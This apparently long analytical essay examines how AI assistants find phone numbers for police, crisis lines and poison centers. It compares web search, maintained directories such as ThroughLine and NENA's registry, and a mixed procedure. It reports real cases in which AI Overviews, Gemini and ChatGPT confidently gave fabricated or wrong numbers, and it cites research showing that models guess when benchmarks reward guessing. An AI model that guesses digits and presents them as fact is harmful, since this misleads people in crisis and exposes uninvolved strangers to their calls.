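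*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) uses a stricter test, which traces each source's support to its origin and counts reposts and paraphrases of the same original as one source. By that standard, a police number almost never has two independent sources, because the number on every correct page came from the department. An assistant that required two would have to refuse most requests for small towns, losing much of the coverage that makes the web attractive.

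A looser version of the rule seems more useful. The assistant could accept one official page and look for a second one from a different office, such as the county dispatch center. If the two agree, the number is less likely to be mistyped or outdated. If they disagree, the assistant can say so. In Billings, for example, it could give 406-657-8200 as the police department's non-emergency number and add that another city page lists 406-657-8460, which may be an office line.

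## The case for answering only from maintained directories

If an assistant gives two numbers for the Billings police and adds that one may be an office line, the caller still has to choose which to dial. People who favor maintained directories would rather have an editor phone the department beforehand to confirm the right number. If no editor has, they want the assistant to say "I don't have a checked number for that" and give only the emergency number.

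A wrong number can harm a person more than a missing one, so an assistant should answer only from maintained directories, even when that seems unhelpful. A maintained directory is also the only source that someone can check in full and correct once for everyone.

### When no number is better than a wrong one

Suppose a correct number saves the caller *s* minutes compared with looking it up, and a wrong number wastes *w* minutes. Giving a number then saves time on average only if its chance of being right is greater than *w* / (*s* + *w*). If a correct number saves two minutes and a wrong one wastes two, the assistant has to be right more than half the time. If a wrong one wastes 18 minutes, the assistant has to be right more than 90% of the time.

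Giving a wrong phone number is probably much worse than giving none. Someone who is told that the assistant has no number knows at once to look elsewhere, and can usually find the city's website with a short search. Someone with a wrong number has no reason to keep looking until it fails. They would discover a disconnected line in seconds, but if they leave a message on an office line at midnight, they may wait until morning for a reply.

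This argument is weak because it assumes that people will keep looking. Someone who has finally decided to ask for a crisis line may not ask twice, so a missing number might do them nearly as much harm as a wrong one. ThroughLine's *Connect your global community to real-time crisis support in 100+ countries*, which markets its directory, makes the similar point that people in crisis are unlikely to seek support unless they can easily reach a service that suits them.

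The reply is that directories cover crisis lines best, so the assistant would seldom have to turn away people in crisis. Most of the people it refused would want a non-emergency police line, and they are usually in a better state to search for themselves. I think this reply mostly works, but only in countries the directory covers.

### A list that somebody can check

At five minutes a call, one person could test every entry in a directory of 1,600 crisis lines in about 133 hours, or a little over three working weeks. Testers can't check every answer from web retrieval, because the assistant composes a new one each time and may pick a different page. They can only check a sample, which may not be typical.

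Errors are also easier to correct in a shared directory. When online searches sent callers to the wrong lines in Deschutes County, the county could post a notice on its own site, but it couldn't make every search engine and assistant use it. If those products had all used one directory, a single correction would have changed every later answer. Model memory is the hardest of the three sources to correct because it has no entry to edit.

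A product that uses a directory can also record which entry it showed and when an editor last checked it. The company can then trace a complaint to a particular entry and the person responsible for it. These records would help the company show that it had met any legal duty to refer people at risk.

### ThroughLine and Find A Helpline

ThroughLine, a small New Zealand firm, owns the directory that matters most to AI companies. Its founder, the former youth worker Elliot Taylor, runs the firm from his home in the countryside, according to Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026). Anyone can search the directory on its website, Find A Helpline. Companies can link to it, embed it in a page or connect their own software to it.

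Reuters reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all hired ThroughLine "in recent years" to direct users to help with self-harm, domestic violence or eating disorders. OpenAI confirmed the relationship but gives no start date on its help page. Anthropic describes the arrangement in a post that mentions tests from November 2025, so it was probably in place by around the end of that year. The source for Google's arrangement is the Reuters report, so both Google's and OpenAI's are hard to date more exactly than "recent years".

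Reuters put the size of ThroughLine's directory at 1,600 helplines in 180 countries, but ThroughLine's *API Overview* gives 1,300 helplines in over 100 countries, and its *For Trust & Safety Teams* gives 178 countries. Presumably the directory has grown and nobody has updated the older pages. An outdated count of countries does little harm, but directories exist to prevent this kind of mistake.

To qualify, a helpline must be free, confidential and available without an appointment, and it must offer emotional support in a crisis. A human must provide that support, "not a chatbot or automated system." ThroughLine scores each candidate on a nine-point system that tests whether it is a legitimate, active helpline, and lists only those that pass at least stage seven. Then it maintains the entries in several ways:

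- It gets the details directly from the helplines and repeats this "regularly".
- It tests selected web addresses, phone numbers and text numbers to see whether they work.
- It audits countries, topics and individual pieces of data for accuracy.
- It makes daily changes in response to what helplines tell it.

ThroughLine's daily work consists of acting on the news it receives, not checking every number. "Regularly" could mean monthly or yearly, and testing selected numbers leaves others untested. If a helpline closed without telling anyone, its entry could therefore stay wrong, and it's hard to say how long.

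### Lists from suicide-prevention bodies

The International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP) doesn't run a crisis center, and its *If you’re in crisis, help is available right now* sends people to Find A Helpline under a partnership with ThroughLine. An assistant can't independently check ThroughLine's entries against the service IASP recommends, because that service is ThroughLine's own.

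The same page describes three networks whose members run crisis lines. Befrienders Worldwide has 349 centers in 32 countries, Lifeline International has members in 20, and IFOTES brings together national associations of telephone emergency services staffed by trained volunteers. Each network should know its own members well, so their lists could be used to check ThroughLine's entries. The lists can't replace ThroughLine, because they leave out any service that never joined, and the two networks with published country counts cover far fewer countries than ThroughLine does.

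### Poison centers

For US poison centers, an assistant has to store only 1-800-222-1222, because the network maintains the list of regional centers behind it. If a center closes or merges with another, the network can send its calls elsewhere and the assistant's entry stays correct. 988 works the same way. The people who maintain the lists behind these national numbers know immediately when something changes, sooner than any outside editor could.

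In France, each poison center has its own number, so a directory would have to store every number and the region it serves. ThroughLine wouldn't supply these numbers, since it counts a service as a helpline only if it offers emotional support, and poison centers give medical advice.

### NENA's registry of answering points

The ideal directory for the woman in Ohio whose brother is in danger in Oregon already exists. NENA, the association of 911 professionals, keeps a registry of contact details for 911 centers throughout the United States. It built the original version more than 20 years before announcing the current one in 2019, and one reason it gives for building it is a situation almost exactly like hers. A dispatcher who takes such a call can enter the distant address, find the center that covers it and get the ten-digit number that the center answers with priority.

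So if she dials 911 by mistake, the dispatcher in Ohio can't transfer her call but may still be able to help by phoning the center in Oregon. Before the registry's current version, finding that center could mean guessing. A copy of NENA's *PSAP Registry* page on an unrelated website quotes a lieutenant at a sheriff's office saying that staff there often looked up a location on Google Maps and guessed which center handled it.

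The registry covers many dispatch centers. StateScoop's *911 call centers get a map to look up other call centers* puts the US total at more than 8,900, including secondary centers, which take calls transferred from other centers. NENA relies on the centers to keep their entries current. It asked them to log in and check their details when it replaced the old registry in September 2020, and the map of which center covers which area began as an estimate from public data. In July 2023, California's 911 office warned local managers that some of the information was outdated or incorrect, according to Cal OES's *Enhanced PSAP Registry and Census* (2023).

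The registry is closed to the public. The federal 911 site once cited unspecified "security reasons" for limiting access to a national list of call centers, probably this registry or a similar one. Those reasons may involve the priority numbers, which dispatchers use to pass emergencies to each other. Ordinary callers could tie up these lines, and hoax callers could use them to hide where they are.

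It is less clear who can use the registry. When the current version launched, StateScoop reported that access was limited to organizations NENA had verified as directly involved in 911, but the article also named suicide-prevention hotlines among the private users of such data. The copied NENA page says that the registry also helps corporations and nonprofits reach distant 911 centers in an emergency. It is free for answering points and verified government public safety staff, so other users may have to pay. NENA gives each approved user a separate login, and software can connect only as part of an approved public safety application.

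An AI company could plausibly get access for its staff. If they learned that a user in another state was about to hurt someone, they would need to reach the right dispatchers quickly, which is one of the uses NENA describes. NENA seems much less likely to let a chatbot read the registry and show the numbers to anyone who asks. Users could extract the whole list one town at a time, and NENA would lose control over who has the priority lines.

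More realistically, the assistant could pass the brother's address to an approved service, which would connect the woman to the right center without showing her the number. No AI company appears to have announced an arrangement like this, and NENA would have to be confident that the service would filter out pranks.

The registry also wouldn't solve the Billings problem, because it exists to help people reach 911 centers in an emergency, and someone reporting a stolen bicycle needs a different line. The FCC publishes a downloadable list of answering points, but built it to track how ready they were for 911 service. The list gives each one's name, state, county and city, but apparently no phone number.

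### Allowing only numbers from the list

In the strictest version of this view, the model never writes a phone number itself. A product could work like this:

1. The model works out what kind of service the person needs and where.
2. Software sends the country and topic to the directory, which returns the matching entries.
3. The model chooses an entry and leaves a blank in its reply where the number should go.
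4. Software fills the blank with the number, the service's name and its hours, copied from the entry.
5. A filter scans the finished reply and removes any other phone number.
6. If the directory has no match, the person sees a fixed message that says so and gives the emergency number for their country.

ThroughLine's software already returns crisis lines by location and topic, and Claude's crisis banner uses these entries. The strict version would extend this to the model's own reply, which can still contain a number from memory. The company would need a second list for national emergency numbers, but it would be short and rarely change.

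The filter would be hard to get right. A ten-digit number is easy to spot, but 911 can also mean a Porsche model, and 988 could be the answer to a sum. Someone who asks the assistant to proofread a letter wouldn't want it to delete the phone number at the top. The company could turn the filter on only when a person seems to want a service, but then the filter would depend on the model to recognize those requests, including any that come up partway through a conversation about something else.

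The rule would also stop the assistant from helping with numbers people already have. If someone asks whether 406-657-8200 is the Billings non-emergency line, the assistant could say only that the number isn't on its list, though they would learn more from a search of the city's site.

A product with a good directory could still give people the wrong crisis line, for example if the model looks up the wrong country or topic. Even a perfect filter can't catch that mistake.

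### Gaps and stale entries

The most serious objection is that directories leave out most of the numbers that vary by place. An assistant limited to them could answer almost no requests for a US non-emergency line, except where a regional body such as NCT9-1-1 keeps a list. Some of the people it turned away would dial 911 instead.

Somebody could build the missing list of non-emergency numbers. If an editor spent ten minutes phoning each of the 5,748 answering points, the work would take about 958 hours, or roughly six months for one person. It would take longer in practice because the police and the sheriff may have separate lines, as they do in Bozeman, and somebody would have to repeat the calls regularly. But it would still cost very little for a company with hundreds of millions of users. The list seems to be missing mainly because nobody has taken on the job, but it still isn't available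 to anyone who asks today.

Some gaps in crisis line coverage are harder to fill because no service exists. ThroughLine reports that only a quarter of countries with fewer than a million people have a helpline. Others lack the money or trained staff, and legal restrictions on suicide in up to 52 countries can discourage people from setting one up. In those countries, giving the emergency number instead may be risky because it could bring the police to someone whose condition the law treats as an offense. A web search might find a hospital or charity that doesn't meet ThroughLine's definition of a helpline but could still help.

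A directory's entries can also go stale, as California found with NENA's registry. ThroughLine claims in its marketing that half the information on some commonly used helpline websites is out of date. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but if the figure is roughly right, the label "directory" is little assurance that the entries are current.

A directory can show how old its entries are. The FCC's public file lists the date each entry last changed. A directory for assistants could also store the date of the last successful check, and the product could withhold any number that nobody had confirmed in the past six months. Web pages often carry no date, and even a dated page may not show whether anyone has checked the phone number since.

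### One supplier and its choices

If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and IASP all rely on ThroughLine, a number can be corrected once for everyone, but one bad entry can also mislead people who use any of the four. Comparing assistants also becomes a weaker safeguard, because a person who doubts ChatGPT's answer and asks Claude may get the same mistake from the same entry.

The service could also become unavailable. ThroughLine's standard API refuses requests beyond a daily limit. The biggest customers presumably have more generous terms, but a small app could reach the limit on a busy day. If its contract allows, an app can protect itself by keeping a recent copy of the entries and storing the most important national numbers separately. Comparing the copy with the lists from Befrienders and Lifeline would also catch some errors.

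A directory's supplier also decides what counts as help. Find A Helpline's *Inclusive Care Policy*, last reviewed in March 2026, requires services to be non-judgmental and gives respect for a user's gender or sexual orientation as an example. Many people would want an assistant to leave out a helpline that condemned gay callers, but in a country with only one helpline, this standard could leave none to list. Where a country has many helplines, Find A Helpline uses a ranking algorithm to choose which to recommend, and most people will probably try the first.

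ThroughLine is developing a chatbot for people who show signs of violent extremism, which would probably work alongside referrals to human services. Taylor told Reuters that the technology was being tested and had no release date. If it goes ahead, ThroughLine will own one of the services it could send people to, which could make its choices about where to send them more delicate.

Web retrieval has the same problem, because search engines also rank services by rules the public can't see. ThroughLine at least publishes its standards, and a helpline it leaves out knows whom to ask why. It would be better still if the company published the full nine-point test, which it currently offers on request.

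### A correct number for a service that fails

An editor can confirm that 988 is the right number without learning what happens to the people who contact it. A lawsuit in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, concerns what happens to them. According to WPXI's *Lawsuit accuses 988 Lifeline, care providers of systemic failures* (2026), a widow is suing 988, several care providers and Vibrant Emotional Health, the nonprofit that administers the line, over her husband's suicide.

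The suit alleges that he contacted 988 on December 30, 2024, and reached an automated system instead of a trained counselor. After answering its prompts, he reached a human counselor and communicated with them until he stopped responding. The suit claims that nobody then tried to follow up or arranged a wellness check, and he was dead by the next day.

*Allegheny County, PA, Firefighter Found Dead* (Nicol, 2026), a report in the trade magazine Firehouse, almost certainly concerns the same case. It describes a lawsuit by the family of a firefighter from Munhall, in the same county. The family alleges that an AI chatbot answered the national suicide hotline and, after he had disclosed his intentions, asked about his pain level and a survey.

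WPXI calls the system automated but doesn't mention AI. A fixed questionnaire that people fill in before reaching a counselor would fit both descriptions, so it's unclear whether a language model was involved. It's also unclear whether he called, texted or used online chat, although "stopped responding" suggests text or chat. All of this comes from one side of a new lawsuit, and the court may find otherwise.

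Nothing in WPXI's account suggests that the man had the wrong number or got it from an AI assistant. An assistant that followed the strict rule would have given the same number, since Find A Helpline lists 988 among the popular nationwide helplines in the United States. If the allegations are true, a man in crisis called a listed service and first reached the kind of automated system that ThroughLine's definition excludes, though he reached a person afterward. Testing whether the number worked wouldn't have revealed this.

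Web retrieval has the same limitation, because 988's own website is also the wrong place to learn how well the service treats people. A directory could do somewhat better by recording how each service answers calls, texts and chats, and whether an automated system comes first. Its editors could find out by contacting the services as an ordinary person would, but every test would take up a counselor's time, so they would have to test sparingly.

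The assistant can also prepare people for a service that doesn't respond well. If a line is busy, OpenAI advises people to keep trying or to switch between phone, text and chat. An assistant could include this advice with the number, and add that anyone in immediate danger should call 911 without waiting for a counselor.

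## The case for choosing the source by the kind of request

Both strict rules do badly on some requests. An assistant that always searches will look up 911 and 988 on the web, which adds little except a risk of getting a well-known number wrong. An assistant limited to directories can't give a number to someone in Billings who wants to report a stolen bicycle. Under the mixed view, the assistant chooses the source by the kind of request: fixed national numbers for immediate danger, a directory for crisis lines and poison centers, and a checked search of official pages for local lines that no directory lists.

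AI companies already do something like this for people in crisis. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, ChatGPT shows localized crisis resources to people in distress and directs them to emergency help in the most serious cases. Anthropic lists 988 and Crisis Text Line for Claude's US users and links everyone else to ThroughLine's directory. Under the mixed view, AI assistants would extend this arrangement to police and poison numbers.

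### A procedure in six steps

1. Judge how urgent the request is. Signs of danger include a crime in progress, a fire, or a person who won't wake up. If the assistant can't tell, it treats the request as possibly urgent.
2. If there may be danger, give the emergency number in the first line, before any search.
3. Establish where the help is needed, which may not be where the user is. If the user hasn't named a place, use the location the product supplies and state the country assumed.
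4. For a crisis line or poison center, copy the entry for that place from the directory.
5. If the directory has no matching entry, search official pages. Show a number only if its digits appear on the agency's own page, and copy the label next to it.
6. Say where the number came from and what to do if it fails.

The second step needs only a short stored list of countries and their emergency numbers. It should also work in products built for other purposes. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, Claude should refer people to emergency services or give basic safety information whenever a life is at risk, even if it can't go into more detail.

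Some requests could call for either an emergency number or a specialist line. OpenAI tells people to call an emergency service, not a crisis line, for an overdose or an injury that needs care. If someone feels suicidal but is in no immediate danger, an assistant should list 988 first and 911 second. If a child has swallowed a cleaning product, it should give 911 if the child is struggling to breathe or won't wake, and the Poison Help line otherwise.

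For the directory step, *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) recommends a continually updated database of each service's location, opening hours, eligibility rules and user-reported reliability. Without one, companies end up correcting individual numbers by hand. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the standing instructions for that model in Claude's apps, tells it to recommend the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline because the older association's line is permanently disconnected. This corrects one number, but somebody had to notice the closure, and products that use the model through the API don't get the correction.

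In the fifth step, software should decide whether a page supports the number, because a model may guess when its search finds nothing useful. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks encourage guessing by giving no credit for "I don't know," so a guess always scores at least as well. Adding search doesn't change that incentive.

The last step matters most for the woman in Ohio. The reply should give her the Oregon number and the agency's name. It should also tell her that if nobody picks up, she should call 911 and start by saying that the emergency is in Oregon, since her own 911 center can look up the number there, as NCT9-1-1 points out.

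Anyone calling about an emergency should have the address ready. Jennifer Lasenyik, a 911 call taker in Cherokee County, Georgia, says in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Gridlock Guy* (2026) that callers often start with landmarks when she needs an address. The address matters even more on some phones. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* on 911.gov, a call center can't locate an internet phone unless its owner has registered an address, and a phone without active service sends no location. Someone who can't speak safely can try texting 911, and should immediately get a message saying so if the area doesn't accept texts.

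If a crisis line is busy, the backup can be another helpline from the directory, as Anthropic suggests. For a non-emergency line, a link to the agency's page is probably enough, with a warning if the number may be an office line.

### When asking for a location takes too long

A clarifying question delays help, which matters little to someone reporting a stolen bicycle but a great deal to someone hiding from a burglar. According to NENA's *New Call-Processing Standard Now Available*, answering points should pick up 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds. A question that takes 15 seconds to read and answer would use as much time as the standard allows for answering the call.

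The assistant should ask where the user is if its chance of having the wrong place, multiplied by the delay a wrong number causes, is more than the time the question takes. If the question takes 20 seconds and a wrong number causes a 20-minute delay, it should ask when its chance of being wrong is above about 1.7%. MaxMind estimates that the error rate is below 1% for the country and at least 25% for the city. The assistant should therefore name the country it has assumed without asking, but ask for the city.

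Crisis lines are harder because some people won't answer a clarifying question. Ashleigh Golden, a psychologist quoted in Hart's *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers*, warns that people in acute distress may give up if they have to troubleshoot. The experts Hart consulted for The Verge still preferred that a chatbot ask first rather than give a wrong number and then ask. Anthropic instead instructs Claude Fable 5.1 to try to address even an ambiguous query before asking for clarification.

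An assistant can often give an answer that is correct wherever the person is. It could write "In the US, call or text 988. If you're somewhere else, tell me the country," and link to Find A Helpline. The same approach works when it isn't clear whether the person in danger is near the user. If someone writes that their sister has just screamed and hung up, the reply can tell them to call 911 if she is nearby and ask for her town if she isn't.

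Sometimes the product already has the person's location. When Hart asked where he was, the assistants from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could all tell him, while Grok and DeepSeek replied that they had no access to that information. An assistant should use the information it has before asking the person a question.

### What a wrong number costs and what no number costs

A simple model helps compare the three views. Let *W* be the harm from getting a wrong number and *N* the harm from getting no number, both measured against getting the right one. The rates below are illustrative, and measured rates could be quite different.

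Suppose a directory answers 60% of requests and 1% of its answers are wrong. Out of 100 people, 0.6 get a wrong number and 40 get none. If *W* is the harm from getting a wrong number and *N* is the harm from getting none, the total harm is 0.6*W* + 40*N*. Suppose the web answers 98% of requests and 8% of its answers are wrong. Then 7.84 people get a wrong number and 2 get none, so the total harm is 7.84*W* + 2*N*.

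Switching from the web to the directory therefore prevents 7.24 wrong numbers but leaves 38 more people without any number. Directory-only is better than web-only if 7.24*W* is more than 38*N*, that is, if *W* is more than about 5.2*N*.

If the assistant tries the directory first and searches the web only for the 40 requests that the directory can't answer, the web search finds numbers for 39.2 of them, of which about 3.1 are wrong. Adding the directory's mistakes brings the totals to about 3.7 wrong numbers and 0.8 missing ones. Both totals are lower than for web-only, so the mixed approach is better than using the web alone, whatever *W* and *N* are.

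The comparison with directory-only does depend on *W* and *N*. Each answer from the web replaces a guaranteed loss of *N* with an 8% chance of losing *W*, so using the web is worthwhile when 0.08*W* is less than *N*, or *W* is less than 12.5*N*.

The table applies these rates to the earlier example. In that example, a correct number saves 2 minutes and a wrong one wastes a further 18 minutes, so *N* is 2 minutes and *W* is 20 minutes.

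| Approach | Wrong numbers per 100 requests | No number per 100 requests | Minutes lost per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directory only | 0.6 | 40 | 92 |
| Web only | 7.8 | 2 | 161 |
| Directory, then web | 3.7 | 0.8 | 76 |

Kalai and colleagues propose an equivalent scoring rule for AI benchmarks. A model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If *t* is 90%, a mistake loses 9 points, the same ratio as 18 minutes wasted to 2 saved. A web search that is right 92% of the time is just above that threshold.

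A company could put a threshold like this in the model's instructions, with a higher one for requests where a mistake would do more harm. It isn't clear how well models would follow it. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier training method that failed to produce different behavior for different thresholds, and proposes a new one to fix this. For phone numbers, software that compares the digits with those on a page is probably more reliable than a model's own confidence.

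The model also treats all wrong numbers alike, though a scammer's number can do far more harm than a dead line. *N* varies too, and it is low for someone who wants a non-emergency line and can look it up in two minutes. The ratio of *W* to *N* is therefore fairly high for non-emergency requests, which are the ones the mixed approach most often sends to the web.

### If the web is worse for small places

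The calculation so far uses the same 8% error rate for every web answer. But the requests that a directory can't answer are mostly for local numbers, and the web error rate may well be higher for those, especially in small places with few official pages.

Suppose the web is wrong 2% of the time on requests that the directory covers and 17% of the time on the rest. Its average is still 8%, so the comparison between web-only and directory-only doesn't change. But the mixed approach now does much worse, because it uses the web only where the web is weak. It gives 7.3 wrong numbers per 100 requests, barely fewer than the 7.8 for web-only. It beats directory-only only while *W* is below about 5.9*N*. In the example with minutes, it loses 147 minutes per 100 requests, compared with 92 for directory-only.

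This is why the procedure limits the search to official pages and checks the digits. Suppose those checks cut the web's error rate on the uncovered requests from 17% to 5%, but let the assistant answer only 70% of them. Then about 2 people in 100 get a wrong number and 12 get none. The loss falls to 64 minutes, and the mixed approach is better than using the directory alone while *W* is below 20*N*.

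An assistant could also vary the rule by place. The web answer is worth giving wherever its error rate is below *N* divided by *W*, which is 10% in this example. If searches do well in cities and badly in rural counties, the assistant could give the number in cities and only a link to the sheriff's website elsewhere. The link would also lower *N*, since the person wouldn't have to find the site. To set this rule, the company would need error rates from test requests in both kinds of place.

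### More parts that can fail

Under the mixed view, an assistant needs a directory, a search tool, a filter and something to choose among them, and any of these can break. Some of this complexity is unavoidable, because a directory-only assistant also has to work out which service the person wants and in which country, and a web-only assistant has to turn the request into a sensible query. The main addition is the decision to fall back on the web, which software can make by checking whether the directory returned an entry.

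With the original rates, the mixed approach gives about four fewer wrong numbers per 100 requests than web-only, so mistakes in choosing the source would have to produce wrong numbers in about four more requests per 100 to cancel that advantage. If the web's errors are concentrated in small places and nobody checks its answers, the margin shrinks to about half a request in 100. The objection is therefore serious for a product that falls back on an unrestricted search.

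If the directory doesn't respond during an outage, careless software might treat this as "no entry" and search the open web for a suicide line. *Relic and Gumi* (2026), which describes a companion agent called Gumi and rules for running it safely, calls for a preapproved reply when the path to help is unavailable, and a record of the failure for a person to review. For a US crisis line, the preapproved reply could be 988. No emergency occurred in Gumi's pilot, so its emergency response went untested. An assistant's backup routes will also run rarely, so the company should occasionally switch off the directory on purpose to test them.

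Separate parts of a product can also contradict each other. When Hart retested Ash, a mental health app, from London, the app's reply gave the US line 988 while a pop-up box offered the correct local services. A product can avoid this by looking up the service once and using the result in both places.

### When the assistant misjudges urgency

The more serious objection is that the procedure starts with a judgment that assistants often get wrong. The company Mpathic tested six major models and found that they still struggle when risk is subtle or builds over a long conversation, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026).

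People also find it hard to tell what kind of crisis a message describes. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues had four experts sort 206 messages into six kinds of mental health crisis or "no crisis." Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When one expert labeled a message an anxiety crisis, another labeled it no crisis about half the time. The best of three models agreed with the experts slightly more than the experts agreed with each other. A better model may therefore not help much if the message doesn't contain enough information to classify it.

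The assistant can limit the harm from misjudging urgency by using it only to order the numbers, not to choose which ones to include. Someone in Billings who asks for the police could see "Call 911 if anyone is in danger. Otherwise, the police non-emergency line is 406-657-8200." If the question is about a barking dog, the non-emergency number can come first. If the assistant misjudges the urgency, the person then spends an extra second or two reading.

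Choosing the source by the kind of request also leaves the hard cases to people with more training. Erie County's *When to Dial 911* advises anyone who is unsure whether something is an emergency to call 911 and let the call taker decide. An assistant can pass on that advice, but doing so for every minor complaint, such as a barking dog, would add to the non-urgent calls that already take up dispatchers' time.

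Putting both numbers in the reply doesn't help if the assistant doesn't realize that the person needs a service. In one test by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, a user mentioned having drafted a farewell letter, and gpt-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, replied with a checklist for leaving a job. The user hadn't asked for a phone number, so an assistant that made the same mistake would never start the procedure. A directory-only or web-only assistant would fail in the same way.

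## How often searched numbers for police and other local services are wrong

The three views differ first on how often a web search gives a wrong number for a local service. Nobody seems to have measured this for police lines, so the 8% error rate in the earlier cost model was only a guess. Police departments, 911 centers and reporters have made a handful of incidents public. We can't calculate a rate from these, but they show how wrong numbers get into answers and which safeguards would have stopped them.

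### Warnings from police and 911 centers

Police in Billings warned residents on Facebook not to use AI to find the non-emergency number after callers reached the wrong places. The department's volunteer coordinator had told Lieutenant Samantha Puckett that some volunteers were getting calls from people who wanted to make a report to dispatch. Puckett dialed one of the wrong numbers and reached a campus store, where staff had received a few such calls over the previous couple of weeks.

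KTVQ's reporter got the dead number by searching for "non-emergency number," and every other number in that AI Overview was wrong too. A search for "non-emergency number, Billings, MT" returned the orthodontist's number, even though adding the town is the usual advice. Puckett said people would find the correct number if they scrolled down a little, so the ordinary results were more accurate than the summary above them. The police reported the problem to Google and expected a fix within a few weeks. KTVQ's story is undated, but it was online by early December 2025.

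In central Oregon, Deschutes County's *Need help, but it's not an emergency?* (2025), issued on October 30, blames online searches, "including AI tools," for calls to the county's unmonitored office lines. It doesn't name a product, a search or a wrong number, so it's unclear whether an AI summary or an ordinary result was at fault. The 911 center noticed the problem because the calls came to its own offices. Those offices would be empty after hours, when people might call about noise, one of the notice's examples of a suitable non-emergency call.

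In June 2025, Google's top result for the non-emergency police line in Salem, Oregon, was the personal number of the husband of Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute. AARP reports that strangers left him voicemails, including one about someone driving erratically on the highway. The caller may well have thought the police had received the report.

AI answers can also lead people to call the police about things the police don't handle. In the Czech town of Česká Lípa, an AI Overview included the false claim that the municipal police coordinated the schedule of on-duty dentists, according to razomua.media's *Google AI mixed up a dental clinic with the police*. Several people called the police line, 156, to ask when the dentist was open. Because 156 was the correct number for the police, checking the digits wouldn't have caught the mistake.

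Google told AARP that AI Overviews are about as accurate as its other established search features, and that billions of queries a day will always produce some oddities, but it gave no figures. Even if the comparison is right, it may not be very reassuring, because those features have a poor record with some police numbers.

### The same errors before AI answers

In December 2010, a worker in the finance department of San Angelo, Texas, started getting several calls a day meant for the city's police, because Google showed his desk number to anyone who searched for "San Angelo Police Department". According to Search Engine Roundtable's *People Search Google For Dialing The Police. Why Not 911?* (2011), he said he had reported the error three times, but it was still there seven weeks later. One day he got 17 calls. A rape victim left a voicemail after hours saying that her attacker was harassing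 her, and he didn't hear it until 14 hours later. The only source is his own post on a Google help forum, but it is the clearest account of harm in any of these cases.

In April 2015, Sergeant James Gomez of the Long Branch police complained on a Google forum that Google was giving out West Long Branch's number instead of his department's. After 23 hours without news, he wrote that public safety was evidently not an issue for Google. A Google community manager then thanked him and promised a private message. According to Search Engine Roundtable, the number was still wrong 12 hours later.

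Police in Park Ridge, Illinois, also struggled to get a correction. CBS News' *Google Lists Wrong Number For Park Ridge Police*, an undated report that doesn't mention AI, says Google listed 847-318-5261 for the department instead of 847-318-5252, which police staff answer at all hours. Only the last two digits differ. The wrong number may have belonged to another desk in the same building, and few residents would have noticed that it was wrong.

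With older errors like the one for the San Angelo police, everyone who searched presumably saw the same wrong number, so Google could have fixed the problem for all of them by correcting one listing. In Billings, the wrong number changed with the wording of the search. An AI error like this is harder to report and fix, because the company may not see the same answer when it tries the search, and correcting one answer may leave the others unchanged.

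### Digits from memory

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) shows how often an early chatbot made up phone numbers when it couldn't look them up. Of its 100,000 replies to machine-written questions, 3,206 contained a phone number. These replies included 2,790 different numbers, of which only 479 appeared in the chatbot's training data, so it apparently made up the other 2,311 (83%).

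The chatbot sometimes gave helpline numbers correctly, especially those that appeared more than 1,000 times in the training data. When a number appeared fewer than 100 times, the chatbot nearly always gave it in the wrong context, for example as its own phone number. The researchers recommended blocking numbers that are rare in the training data. Models have improved a lot since 2022, so these percentages are out of date, but a small town's police line is still rare in training data.

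Google's model most likely produced the Salem number from memory, because as far as Mitchell could tell, her husband's number wasn't anywhere else on the internet for it to copy. The Billings numbers are harder to explain. A newsroom AI director asked Google's AI Mode about them, and it answered that language models often fail to recall precise information such as phone numbers. That is true in general, but AI Mode probably had no record of what happened in Billings, and the orthodontist's number could just as easily have come from a badly organized web page.

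A recent case in Spain shows that AI assistants still give out wrong numbers. *El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a man named Fernando who got at least eight calls and messages between August and October 2026 that were meant for businesses he had nothing to do with. One woman demanded a refund from an online pharmacy, then sent him a screenshot in which Google's Gemini Flash gave his number as the pharmacy's WhatsApp contact. Others contacted him about a used mountain bike, a car wash or an order of mangoes. Gemini Flash was the source in most of the cases he could trace. In another, ChatGPT gave his number to a man looking for work as a cook.

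Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) gives two main explanations. Fernando has had the number only since 2021, and the AI safety researcher Linda Petrini thinks it may once have appeared on commercial pages that ended up in the training data. José Hernández-Orallo, an AI researcher at Cambridge and Valencia, suggests that models could produce the number without any such page, because they don't choose digits quite at random and may generate some combinations repeatedly.

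Spanish mobile numbers have nine digits, so two companies' models would almost never produce the same one by chance. Either explanation could account for the match. The variety of businesses fits Hernández-Orallo's explanation better, since a number that had belonged to one shop should mostly get calls from that shop's customers. An ordinary Google search for the number found nothing, but this doesn't rule out an old page that has since disappeared. Google said the error may have been a hallucination.

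In the same case, one woman sent Fernando an inquiry about a gynecological treatment, along with her name and photograph. People who describe a crime on a stranger's voicemail could reveal private details in the same way, possibly including their address.

Checking the digits against the retrieved pages would catch errors like these. *HalluDetect* (2025), a paper on hallucinations in legal chatbots, treats a phone number that isn't in the retrieved documents as an especially serious error. In one example, a chatbot named a consumer commission in Tripura, India, and gave two phone numbers for it. Neither the name nor the numbers were in the documents it had retrieved. The grading model scored the name 4 for severity and the phone numbers 5. The numbers might have been right, but the user would have had to dial them to find out.

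### Similar names and old pages

An assistant can give the wrong agency's number even when the agencies' websites are accurate, because some agencies have similar names, such as those of Long Branch and West Long Branch. It can also confuse people with the same name. In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, Novak (2026) says he asked ChatGPT for his own number in California and got the number of another Matt Novak near Los Angeles.

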